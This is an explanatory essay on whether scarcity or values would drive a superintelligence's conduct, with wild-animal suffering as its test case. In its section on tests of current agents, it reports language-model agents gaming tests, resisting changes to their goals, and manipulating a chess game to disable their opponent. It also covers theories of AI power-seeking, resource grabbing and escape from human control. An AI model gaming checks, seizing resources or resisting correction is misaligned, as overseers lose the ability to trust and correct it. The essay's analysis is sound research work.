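# Whether Resources or Moral Motives Would Explain What a Superintelligence Does

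## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at prediction, planning and achieving goals. None exists yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 appeal to prohibit its development, many leading AI companies aim to build a superintelligence in the coming decade, meaning a system that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of such systems, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knows of no standard definition. He defines it as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. The gap he has in mind is more like the one between a person and a mouse than the one between Einstein and the average person.

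A superintelligence could do a great deal that people cannot, perhaps including ending most of the suffering on Earth. People disagree about how to predict whether it would. Some focus on its resources, because matter, energy and time are finite even for a superintelligence, and using them for one thing leaves less for others. Others focus on its values, and some of them expect that an agent able to prevent suffering would do so.

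Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use "suffering risk" to mean the possibility of an outcome with vastly more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history. They think a superintelligence could either cause such an outcome or prevent it. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and argue that if even a small fraction of them lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would reach that scale.

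### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, which implies neither wisdom nor kindness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because their predictions are checked against the same world. Any competent model of a webcam pointed at the sky, for example, will predict blue, grey or black. Steering also requires a goal, which skill does not supply, so two equally able generals can fight on opposite sides of a war.

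Yudkowsky and Soares support this division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent which pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources by its own standards or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities for what will happen and a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The theorem does not specify which outcomes the utility function favours.

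The philosopher David Pearce does not accept so narrow a notion of intelligence. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from his longer paper *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he reserves the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for an agent that also understands what experiences are like for those who have them. An unfeeling machine that could outplan all of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition but not Pearce's. Bostrom's usage is safer for the question at hand because, as he notes, a system can fall short of many ideals of reason and still exert enormous influence on the world. Including concern for others in the definition would also settle the question without an argument.

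A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with a final goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, explains the difference with Bostrom's stock example of a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might take up mining to get metal for paperclips, but it would switch to something else if mining stopped helping. Petersen adds that the distinction can be unclear when a final goal is abstract. For example, the machine might have to decide whether a staple, or a clip 20 nanometres long, counts as a paperclip. An agent that answers such questions is partly working out what its final goal is.

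Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, a tendency Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Resources are the clearest example. Bostrom observes that even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring matter and energy after making them, to check repeatedly that it had really made 32, if no other action served its goal better.

Relieving suffering can be an end in itself or a means to something else. A dairy farmer may treat a lame cow out of pity or because lame cows give less milk, and an onlooker would see the same treatment either way. The difference appears when circumstances change. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about computing the digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as that yields more digits, but turns on them once it expects to get more by destroying humanity.

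### What an agent can afford and what it prefers

Any choice results from two things: what the agent can afford and what it prefers. A small model keeps them apart. Let R be everything the agent has to spend, with matter, energy and time rolled into a single budget for simplicity. The agent can put all R units into its main project, whatever that is, or it can set aside c units to relieve some particular body of suffering and leave R − c for the project. Write V(x) for the value the agent places on a project that receives x units, and w for the value it places on the relief. It relieves the suffering when both of these conditions hold:

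c ≤ R (it can afford the relief)

w > V(R) − V(R − c) (it values the relief more than what the project loses)

The right-hand side of the lower line is the opportunity cost of the relief, meaning the best alternative use that the agent gives up when it spends the resource. Petersen mentions that some philanthropists now give money to AI safety that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation. The opportunity cost of that money is the lives it would have saved. The cost share is the fraction c/R of the agent's total resources that the action uses. Because the opportunity cost depends on how much the agent values its project, it can outweigh w even when the cost share is tiny.

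It also depends on the shape of V. An agent has linear preferences if each additional unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. It has diminishing returns if each additional unit is worth less than the last, as a tenth coat is worth less to most people than the first.

The model also helps define preventable suffering, which is suffering that an agent knows of and could stop at a cost it can bear. "Can bear" has to refer to the agent's means, because if it referred to what the agent was willing to give up, no agent could ever leave preventable suffering in place, and there would be nothing to explain. At least, c must not exceed R, and the clear cases are those where the cost share is small. The moral duty that many philosophers defend has a similar limit. Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, describe an obligation to reduce suffering unless doing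 so would breach a more stringent moral requirement or be overly burdensome.

Their subject is wild-animal suffering, the pain that hunger, disease, parasites and predators cause animals in nature. People today cannot prevent most of it in the sense just given, because nobody knows how to stop it without unacceptable sacrifice. A superintelligence might be able to, which makes wild-animal suffering a good test case.

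Two tests show whether resources or values explain a choice. The wealth test varies the agent's resources while holding its values fixed. If the agent would have acted differently with more resources, scarcity was holding it back. The values test does the reverse, and if the agent would have acted differently with other values and the same resources, its values made the difference.

Suppose that relieving some suffering takes 10 units of resources, and that each unit used on an agent's main project is worth 1 point to the agent. Bostrom's pi agent places no value on relief, so w is 0. It computes more digits with 1,000 units than with 5, but it never relieves any suffering unless doing so helps it compute digits. A second agent values the relief at 12 points. It can't provide the relief with 5 units, but with 10 it does, because the relief is worth more to it than the 10 points it gives up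 on its project.

An agent between these two cares about the relief, but values it at only 8 points. If its preferences are linear, it never acts, because providing relief always takes 10 points from its project, however many resources it has. Diminishing returns change the result. Suppose the first 20 units of its project are worth 1 point each and every later unit is worth a tenth of a point. Once the agent has 1,000 units, providing relief takes only 1 point from its project, so it acts.

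| Agent | With 5 units | With 10 units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about digits of pi | no relief | no relief | no relief |
| Values relief at 12, linear preferences | cannot afford it | relief | relief |
| Values relief at 8, linear preferences | cannot afford it | no relief | no relief |
| Values relief at 8, diminishing returns | cannot afford it | no relief | relief |

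Whether resources or values explain what an agent does therefore depends on how many resources it has. The values test shows no effect at 5 units, because even the most compassionate agent imaginable would have too few to act. With 1,000 units, every agent in the table has enough, and any remaining differences come from what the agents want.

Scarcity explains an act only if a change in the agent's resources would have changed the act. An opportunity cost alone is not enough. One can always say that the pi agent had better uses for its resources, but "better" here means better by the agent's own values, and no amount of extra wealth would change its conduct.

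### Three views

The resource view holds that scarcity of matter, energy and time best explains what a superintelligence would do. On this view, when a superintelligence leaves suffering alone or declines to create more of it, it does so because it has better uses for the same resources.

On the moral view, a superintelligence would come to care about suffering and act on that concern. Many who hold this view think indifference to another's pain is partly a failure of understanding, which a sufficiently intelligent agent would overcome.

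The orthogonality view holds that a superintelligence's values determine what it does, but that almost any values can go with any level of intelligence. On this view, a superintelligence might devote itself to ending suffering or to computing pi.

Pearce defends a strong form of the moral view, on which a full-spectrum superintelligence could not wantonly hurt anyone, "whether by neglect or design". Petersen defends a weaker form, on which an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. Bostrom, on the other side, presents orthogonality as a thesis about what is possible in principle, and adds that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to build into a machine. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.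 Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies directly to those who expect intelligence to bring good goals with it.

The moral view and the orthogonality view both accept that a superintelligence's values would decide what it did. They disagree about whether those values would be good, which is a separate claim and needs separate evidence. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person playing the chess program Stockfish, who cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win. In the same way, they argue, the smarter an agent is, the surer an observer can be that it will reach whatever outcome it steers toward. This is a reason to think that values decide what a superintelligence does, but not that its values would be good. If they are bad, greater skill makes matters worse. The right-hand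 column of the table shows rich agents acting differently because they want different things, but it cannot show which row a real superintelligence would occupy.

### What "aligned" promises

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend. Those intentions may not include concern for every being that can suffer, so an aligned superintelligence could serve people faithfully while giving no weight to animals.

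Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), says an aligned system could either have values its makers have locked in or be corrigible, meaning that it does what the people in charge tell it and lets them change its goals. Locked-in values help animals only if they include concern for animals. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models does mention the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings (those capable of experience), but as one value among many to weigh. Dickens guesses that an AI built on such a document would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it served. He also doubts that anyone should want an AI that takes drastic action on its own ethical views, because of what it might do if those views were slightly wrong.

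Wild animals may be a harder case than factory farming. Dickens expects that a superintelligence would invent cheap synthetic meat, which would spare farm animals even if no one cared about them. But many people want nature to exist, and an AI that preserved it for them could leave wild animals suffering.

Coherent extrapolated volition, an older and more ambitious proposal that Yudkowsky set out in 2004, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The philosopher Adrià Moret notes that its defenders may think this enough to protect non-human beings, if those beings ought to count. Dickens once expected alignment to take roughly this form, and therefore to go well for all sentient beings. He now puts the chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals at 80 percent if its makers find a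 deep solution of that kind, and at 50 percent if today's methods turn out to suffice. Weighted by how likely he thinks each route is, these average 70 percent. He calls the estimates speculation, and the 50 percent means that he doesn't know which way it would go.

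## The resource view: why a superintelligence would still have to economise

### Physical limits

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times the power humanity uses today. A superintelligence that captured all of it would still have a finite amount of power to divide between uses.

Computation uses part of that energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so the Sun's whole output could power at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. A computer running at 3 kelvin could erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy, but a surface a hundred times colder radiates only a hundred-millionth as much heat per square metre, so the computer would need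 an enormous amount of material to get rid of its heat. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, can in principle go below the limit, but using less energy per step requires running the computer more slowly.

On Earth, heat would become a problem long before fuel ran short. Machines that released about a hundred times as much heat as humanity does now would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. An agent that wanted far more computation than those machines could provide would have to build in space or accept a much hotter planet.

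Distance would limit how quickly a superintelligence could communicate and how much of the universe it could reach. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.25 light-years away, so a reply to a question sent to a machine there would take at least eight and a half years to arrive. Because the universe is expanding, even a probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. The observable universe extends to about 46.5 billion light-years, so less than 5 percent of its volume is still reachable. Each year, the boundary of the reachable region moves inward by about one light-year, which permanently removes roughly one part in 5.5 billion of its volume.

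### Why an agent would gather more than it needs

These limits matter to an agent only if it has uses for what it lacks. The argument that nearly any advanced AI would have such uses goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008) describes "drives" that an AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them, including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In another 2007 paper, he expects efficiency to lead to compressed data, atomically precise structures and reversible computation. His later essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. It would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

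Bostrom dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reasons to do so. His 2012 argument starts with the objection that a superintelligence with no society to impress might be content with enough hardware to run its own mind. People gather far more than they need, but they do much of this for status.

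Bostrom answers that this underestimates what resources could do. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything. It could run its own mind faster or for longer, make backups, build defences or create new lives and civilisations. These projects could easily use up more than one planet's resources.

Mature technology would also make resources cheap to get. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. Once an agent had built and launched one successful probe, its copies could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lived there. In the terms of the earlier model, where V(R) is the value of a project that receives R units, another unit is worth acquiring if

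V(R + 1) − V(R) > q

where q is the cost of getting the unit, measured in the same value. Better technology tends to raise the left side by adding uses, and it pushes q toward zero. Diminishing returns shrink the left side, but expansion can continue for as long as q shrinks too.

An agent with modest goals may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips can keep checking its count, though each check is worth less than the one before. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build stronger defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to run it.

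Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose an agent discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 100 units ten years later. At launch, those 100 units are worth about 90 to the agent. If the launch is a hundred million years away, both the resources used and the gain are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but the gain is still worth about 90 times as much as the resources used. The agent would therefore reject the later launch only if it were too impatient to make the first.

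Bostrom makes several exceptions. Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent lacks an efficient way to travel through space, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything. He says nobody fully understands how rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning. An agent's final goal might also rule out developing some technology.

### A model of an agent that takes what is useful

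Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put this reasoning into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide a universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step, an agent distributes resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of one term per region, and each term depends on that region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. It knows how every action will turn out and chooses the best plan that its resources allow.

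The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources to start but returns them and produces something extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make and later return it. Suppose a cheap lunch in one region, h, would supply the resources for a plan that yields more utility in the other regions than the agent could get there without taking anything from h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to h, every optimal plan takes resources from h.

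They extend the result to an agent that does care about h. Let Δ be the difference, by the agent's own standards, between the best and the worst that could happen there. Every optimal plan still takes resources from h if

b − u > Δ

A plan that takes nothing from h yields at most u elsewhere, plus the value of h in its best state. A plan that exploits h yields b elsewhere, and even if it leaves h in its worst state, the value there is at most Δ below the best. Exploiting h is therefore better if b exceeds u by more than Δ.

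They illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently ruins that bit. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s and values them more in some regions than in others.

A simple example has two regions of four bits each. Region A starts as 0000, and the agent gets 1 point for every 1 there. Region H starts as 1111, and the agent gets w points for every 1 there. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to flip the other two, so A yields 2 points. If it burns all of H, it can flip all four bits in A and get 4 points. Here b − u is 2 and Δ is 4w, so the agent burns H if w is below one half and leaves it alone if w is above one half.

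Suppose H starts as 1010 and its inhabitants want to keep that pattern. No value of w protects them, because the agent burns their bits for energy if w is low and turns their 0s into 1s if w is high. An agent's concern for a region does not help the people in it if the agent wants something different from what they want.

The theorem assumes that regions are neatly separate and that the agent stands outside the physical world and can foresee everything, none of which would be true in reality. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model may reveal little about which strategies a limited system would find. But they think it rebuts the view that a superintelligence would ignore Earth because space has far more energy. An agent with more resources elsewhere would still have reason to take Earth's, unless taking them used up more than they provided. An average square metre of land receives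 around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Working out how much an agent would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight requires a separate calculation.

### Whether usefulness leads to pursuit

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to make it because he values the money less than the time it would take. An agent whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources.

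Gallow tests the idea of instrumental convergence by imagining a rational agent with random desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random degree of desirability, independent of the others. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more than two acts or a series of choices, he finds that it tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep its desires as they are and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. The biases he does find can also be small. In one example, an agent picks among three acts that leave different amounts to chance, with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

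Even if no plan is more likely than another to be the best, the best plan may be very likely to begin in a particular way. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, nine of which start with building a power station. If each is equally likely to be the best, the best one has a nine in ten chance of starting with the power station. Gallow uses similar reasoning to explain the bias toward having more choices later, but denies that this is a bias toward resources or survival. He imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with another choice each time it survives. A bias toward more choices would lead it to play. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether resources make more plans possible. Energy and matter usually do, because so many different projects need them.

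Another weak point is the assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. Gallow told commenters on a draft that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what they would use instead. It's a fair question, but his even odds still depend on a distribution that real AI systems may not follow.

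Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He describes each situation by the lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome, and he draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent will more likely than not choose the first. If the first situation's range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

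Suppose, for example, that there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can't push the chance of any of them below 20 percent, while a rich agent can get it down to 10 percent. The poor agent can therefore give its favourite outcome at most a 60 percent chance, and the rich agent can give its own favourite 80 percent. Being rich is better whichever outcome the agent prefers, so it would give something up or take some risk to become rich.

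Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power work roughly like this. He admits the comparison is idealised, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in many cases no general notion of power can rank the options. He expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a superintelligence could be one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a different result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Roughly, they prove that states with many options are better for most reward functions. "Most" is measured by taking any set of rewards, reassigning them to the states in every possible way, and counting how often each choice comes out ahead.

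For instance, suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. In four of the six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, the highest reward is in the room, so the agent avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would, for similar reasons, tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

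Thorstad objects that counting reward functions reveals little about the agent that someone builds. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his preferences among these options would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. A trained AI also gets its values from a particular process, which need not resemble shuffling.

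He adds a thought experiment in which shutting down an agent sends it to Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That would give designers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, so it seems much more likely that the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will want.

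This is a serious problem for arguments that count goals, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead prove a theorem that applies to any particular utility function meeting its conditions. An agent would fall outside the theorem only if it cared enough about the region in question, could not gain more resources from it than it spent, or was not a maximiser of the kind they describe.

Thorstad also separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that he wants money but would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight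 to the welfare of people elsewhere. The resource view does not need the claim about disempowerment. But if concern for others can limit what an agent takes, scarcity does not fully explain even what the agent acquires.

A newer criticism, made in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, is that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep the goal it is gathering resources for. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to one of its goals. If this is right, an agent could start a million-year project and later lose interest without being irrational. It would still have reason to gather resources while it had the goal, but long-range predictions about its expansion would be less reliable.

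### Tests on today's AI agents

Experiments can test whether current AI systems take resources nobody told them to take. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven frontier models administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and could see the names of the upcoming tasks and the results of its tests.

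The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without seeking power, but where extra access or resources might look useful. For example, a model that had to restrict remote logins to users with a key could quietly add a key of its own. Anything beyond the minimum a task required could count as power-seeking. Resource acquisition, one of five categories, included hoarding, unnecessary data collection and diverting computing time from other programs.

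The experiment covered 2,800 tasks under four conditions, which varied whether the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests and whether they warned that people would review its work for shortcuts. AI judges assessed the transcripts but tended to flag too much, so the researchers used human annotations to correct for their errors. The corrected rate of power-seeking across all categories was between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. The judges detected every case in a control test where the prompts explicitly called for power-seeking, so the low rates probably aren't due to missed cases. Azarm and colleagues found more pronounced problems with models that gamed their tests or resisted changes to their goals.

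The result is good evidence that these models rarely acquire extra resources during routine work. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a model configuring a server has little use for more resources and few ways to get them. Bostrom's argument applies when resources are useful and easy to get. The models also learned from human writing and from training as assistants, which may have taught them restraint that an agent trained differently would lack.

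Agents may behave differently when permitted methods are failing. Azarm and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to win against a chess program. Some agents that were losing manipulated the game and disabled their opponent. This behaviour is closer to that of Omohundro's chess robot, although the agents took control of the game rather than money or computing power.

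In other tests, models used too little of what they had. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Most of the models estimated a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was part of a larger task, in some cases because they took too few measurements. The tests date from early 2025 and newer models may be more thorough, but the systems tested did not pursue goals as relentlessly as the maximisers in the formal models.

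### What acquisition leaves open

The resource view reasonably predicts that a superintelligence with far-reaching goals and no strong objection to expansion would gather matter and energy early, reduce waste and keep expanding while the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Both an agent that wanted digits of pi and one that wanted to end suffering would do this, since the second would need energy and probes to reach suffering on other worlds. An observer therefore could not tell from the first probes which goal the agent had.

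The agent with 32 paperclips and an agent with linear preferences might both acquire everything they could reach, yet use it very differently. Because resources would be scarce, using them for one purpose would mean giving up another, and each agent's values would determine which trade-offs it accepted. For the agent with 32 paperclips, another galaxy would only make its count slightly more reliable, so even a faint interest in something else could lead it to give the galaxy up. The agent with linear preferences would demand far more in return.

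## Why spreading suffering might be a poor use of resources

An aligned superintelligence that controlled the matter and energy of many galaxies could reproduce Earth's wild-animal suffering on millions of planets if the people it served loved nature enough to ask for worlds with forests, predators and parasites.

According to an old argument, spreading suffering is unlikely because people would rather use the planets for something else. A commenter on *Alice and Bob on big picture worldviews*, an online discussion of long-term priorities, argued on efficiency grounds that an AI that promoted human welfare and ignored animals would probably replace human bodies with computers running human minds, and wild animals with more computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Even if some people kept bodies that needed food, growing whole animals to feed them would waste energy. The commenter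 expects wild animals to disappear for much the same reason if the AI cares about nobody.

### The premises and the steps

The fuller form of the argument starts from three premises:

1. Wild-animal suffering is the largest source of suffering in the world today, and it is bad.
2. Longtermism is correct, meaning roughly that improving the far future is a moral priority.
3. Suffering does not matter overwhelmingly more than flourishing.

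Tomasik supports the first premise in *The Importance of Wild Animal Suffering* by pointing out that wild animals vastly outnumber the animals on farms, in laboratories and in people's homes. But their numbers don't show how good or bad their lives are. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* accepts that nature contains a lot of suffering but doubts that anyone can be confident it outweighs the happiness. If the suffering doesn't outweigh the happiness, a universe full of wildlife would be less of a disaster, and there would be less need to argue that it won't happen.

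Given longtermism, most of what is at stake lies in futures where a superintelligence reshapes the reachable universe to suit some goal. The suffering of animals alive today is tiny by comparison. An aligned superintelligence would reshape the universe to suit people, who mostly want good lives for themselves, their friends and families, and their descendants. Many also want nature to exist, but resources are finite, and giving a planet to wildlife means not using it for anything else. Wild-animal suffering could outweigh human flourishing only if people gave nature a very large share of the universe.

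People say they value wild places, but they have usually preferred to use land for farms, roads and houses. Much less of Earth's land is untouched today than 100 or 200 years ago, and conservationists have struggled to slow the change. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, because it comes from what people choose when they have to give something up.

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence working for people would presumably get more flourishing from each unit of matter and energy than nature gets suffering. The superintelligence would be trying to produce flourishing, whereas the suffering in nature is a by-product of evolution. Human-like minds would be enough for this, especially in bodies that used less energy than ours, so it wouldn't require anything as exotic as matter engineered for pure pleasure.

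Sotala and Gloor report a related argument from Carl Shulman. If a civilisation can produce extreme pleasure as efficiently as extreme suffering, even a weak preference for pleasure could leave the universe with more happiness than misery. But deliberate cruelty would be efficient too, a danger that the land-use argument does not address. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that a future in which someone set out to torture people would contain more suffering than a world covered in rainforest.

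### What the land record supports

At Tremlett's online *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), Jo, an animal welfare worker, argued that people's moral intentions have so far had almost no connection with the total welfare of animals, which has changed mainly because people used land for their own purposes. This fits the assumption that human interests, rather than feelings about animals, will determine how much wildlife there is.

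The argument is stronger for other planets than for Earth, because a barren planet has no wildlife until somebody puts it there, while Earth already has nature that would take work to remove. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) mentions estimates that terraforming, or making a planet enough like Earth for Earth's life to survive on it, would take at least thousands of years. He expects digital minds, which don't need such planets, to arrive much sooner.

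But people also set land aside for nature. Governments now formally protect about a sixth of the world's land, though much of it is too steep, dry or remote to be of much use for farming. So the history of land use is good evidence that people won't give nature nearly everything, but not that they will give it almost nothing.

### The proportion and the amount

Suppose people give a share s of their resources to nature and the rest to flourishing. Each unit given to nature produces N units of suffering, after subtracting any happiness there, and each unit given to flourishing produces F units of flourishing. Suffering outweighs flourishing if

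sN > (1 − s)F

which rearranges to

s > F/(F + N)

If flourishing and suffering are equally intense per unit of resources, more than half of all resources would have to go to nature for the future to be bad on balance. If flourishing is nine times as intense (F = 9N), the threshold is 90 percent. Nothing in the history of land use suggests that people with a choice would give nature that much, so on these assumptions the argument succeeds.

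Now suppose people have a billion Earth-sized habitats and leave only 0.1 percent of them, a million habitats, wild. With F = 9N, the flourishing elsewhere outweighs the suffering almost 9,000 to one, yet there is a million times as much wild-animal suffering as on Earth today. Animals have lived on Earth for roughly 600 million years. If they had always suffered at today's rate, the million habitats would produce as much suffering as that whole history in about 600 years.

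A billion habitats is also a reasonable assumption. *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, an essay on how wildlife might spread beyond Earth, estimates that our galaxy has roughly 300 million habitable planets, and Sotala and Gloor cite work suggesting that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies.

Sotala and Gloor call it a "net suffering outcome" when, at some point, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. They call it an "astronomical suffering outcome" when suffering reaches the scale of a suffering risk, even if only a fraction of the population suffers severely. The resource argument is a reason to expect that wildlife will not bring about a net suffering outcome, but a very weak reason to expect that it will not bring about an astronomical one.

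The distinction also affects how much a small risk should count. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the Wild Animal Initiative, notes that the number of animals on Earth cannot fall below zero, while people could seed a very large number of planets with life. Replacing all of Earth's nature with computers would remove at most one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering. A 1 percent chance that people would fill a million habitats with wildlife would add an expected 10,000 Earths' worth.

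Jo reasons in much this way. Jo guesses that an AI that had escaped human control would have a 0.1 percent chance or less of spreading animals to other planets, and that an AI friendly to humans would be at least ten times as likely to do it. Jo thinks most futures of either kind would be good for animals, but that the rare bad ones are so much worse that they could outweigh the good ones on average. Jo holds these guesses lightly, and the conclusion depends on them. Still, the resource argument would remove the worry only if it showed that the spread of wildlife was extraordinarily unlikely, rather than just unlikely.

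### Leftover planets and determined minorities

The argument assumes that people would want any planet given to nature for something else. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* questions this. Although it suggests that an advanced civilisation would be more likely to dismantle or settle planets than fill them with animals, one that valued wildlife only a little might still send it to planets too far away to be useful or made of materials nobody needed.

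Even a faint liking for wildlife is enough reason to give it a planet that has no other use, because almost nothing is lost. Protected mountains and deserts on Earth are a small-scale example. An old galaxy-spanning civilisation might have few unused planets, since better technology tends to make more things useful, but a younger one that is expanding quickly could have many.

Wildlife also does not have to be a popular cause to receive resources. If everyone controls an equal share of the universe, and one person in a thousand gives their whole share to nature, nature gets 0.1 percent. It gets the same if one person in a hundred gives a tenth of their share. The argument uses revealed preferences to describe what people do on average, which can obscure a small group that feels very strongly.

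Such a group already exists. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who urges humanity in his 1994 book *The Millennial Project* to carry life from star to star and calls refusing the task "a crime of unutterable magnitude". *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* examines several reasons people give for creating new biospheres, including that ecosystems have worth in themselves and that spreading life would have meaning. It concludes that none of them justifies copying wild ecosystems, given the risk of widespread suffering. This moral objection, though, would restrain only the people it persuaded.

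Spreading suffering could also take few resources. Tomasik expects small capsules that start life on a planet to be easier to send out than probes designed to rescue animals already living there. A capsule of microbes might need hundreds of millions of years to produce anything that could suffer, and someone else might take over the planet before then. People who wanted animals soon would have to use resources on terraforming, so the resource argument is much stronger against them.

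A good enough virtual forest could satisfy most visitors without containing anything that feels pain. But *Wild animal welfare in the far future* points out that people with enormous resources need not settle for the efficient option. Some would want a real forest, just as collectors today pay for an original painting when they could have an excellent print.

### Suffering that helps the agent

Suffering could continue even if wild animals vanished. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) considers a superintelligence that destroys Earth's biosphere while harvesting the Sun's energy, in a future that may also contain digital minds. Suffering would then depend on how those minds fare, and scarcity can increase their suffering rather than reduce it.

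According to the resource argument, suffering uses up resources that people want for other purposes. But some suffering may help an agent get what it wants. Sotala and Gloor observe that pain guides animals' behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so, since it is the mechanism that evolved. A superintelligence that needed worker robots or software agents might build them to feel pain if that made them work most efficiently.

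They add a reason why such workers might have little happiness to make up for it. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesized that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape from something feared, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play and exploration, which build skills, relationships and other resources over time. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in control might value workers that responded predictably to trouble and have little use for workers that accumulated resources of their own.

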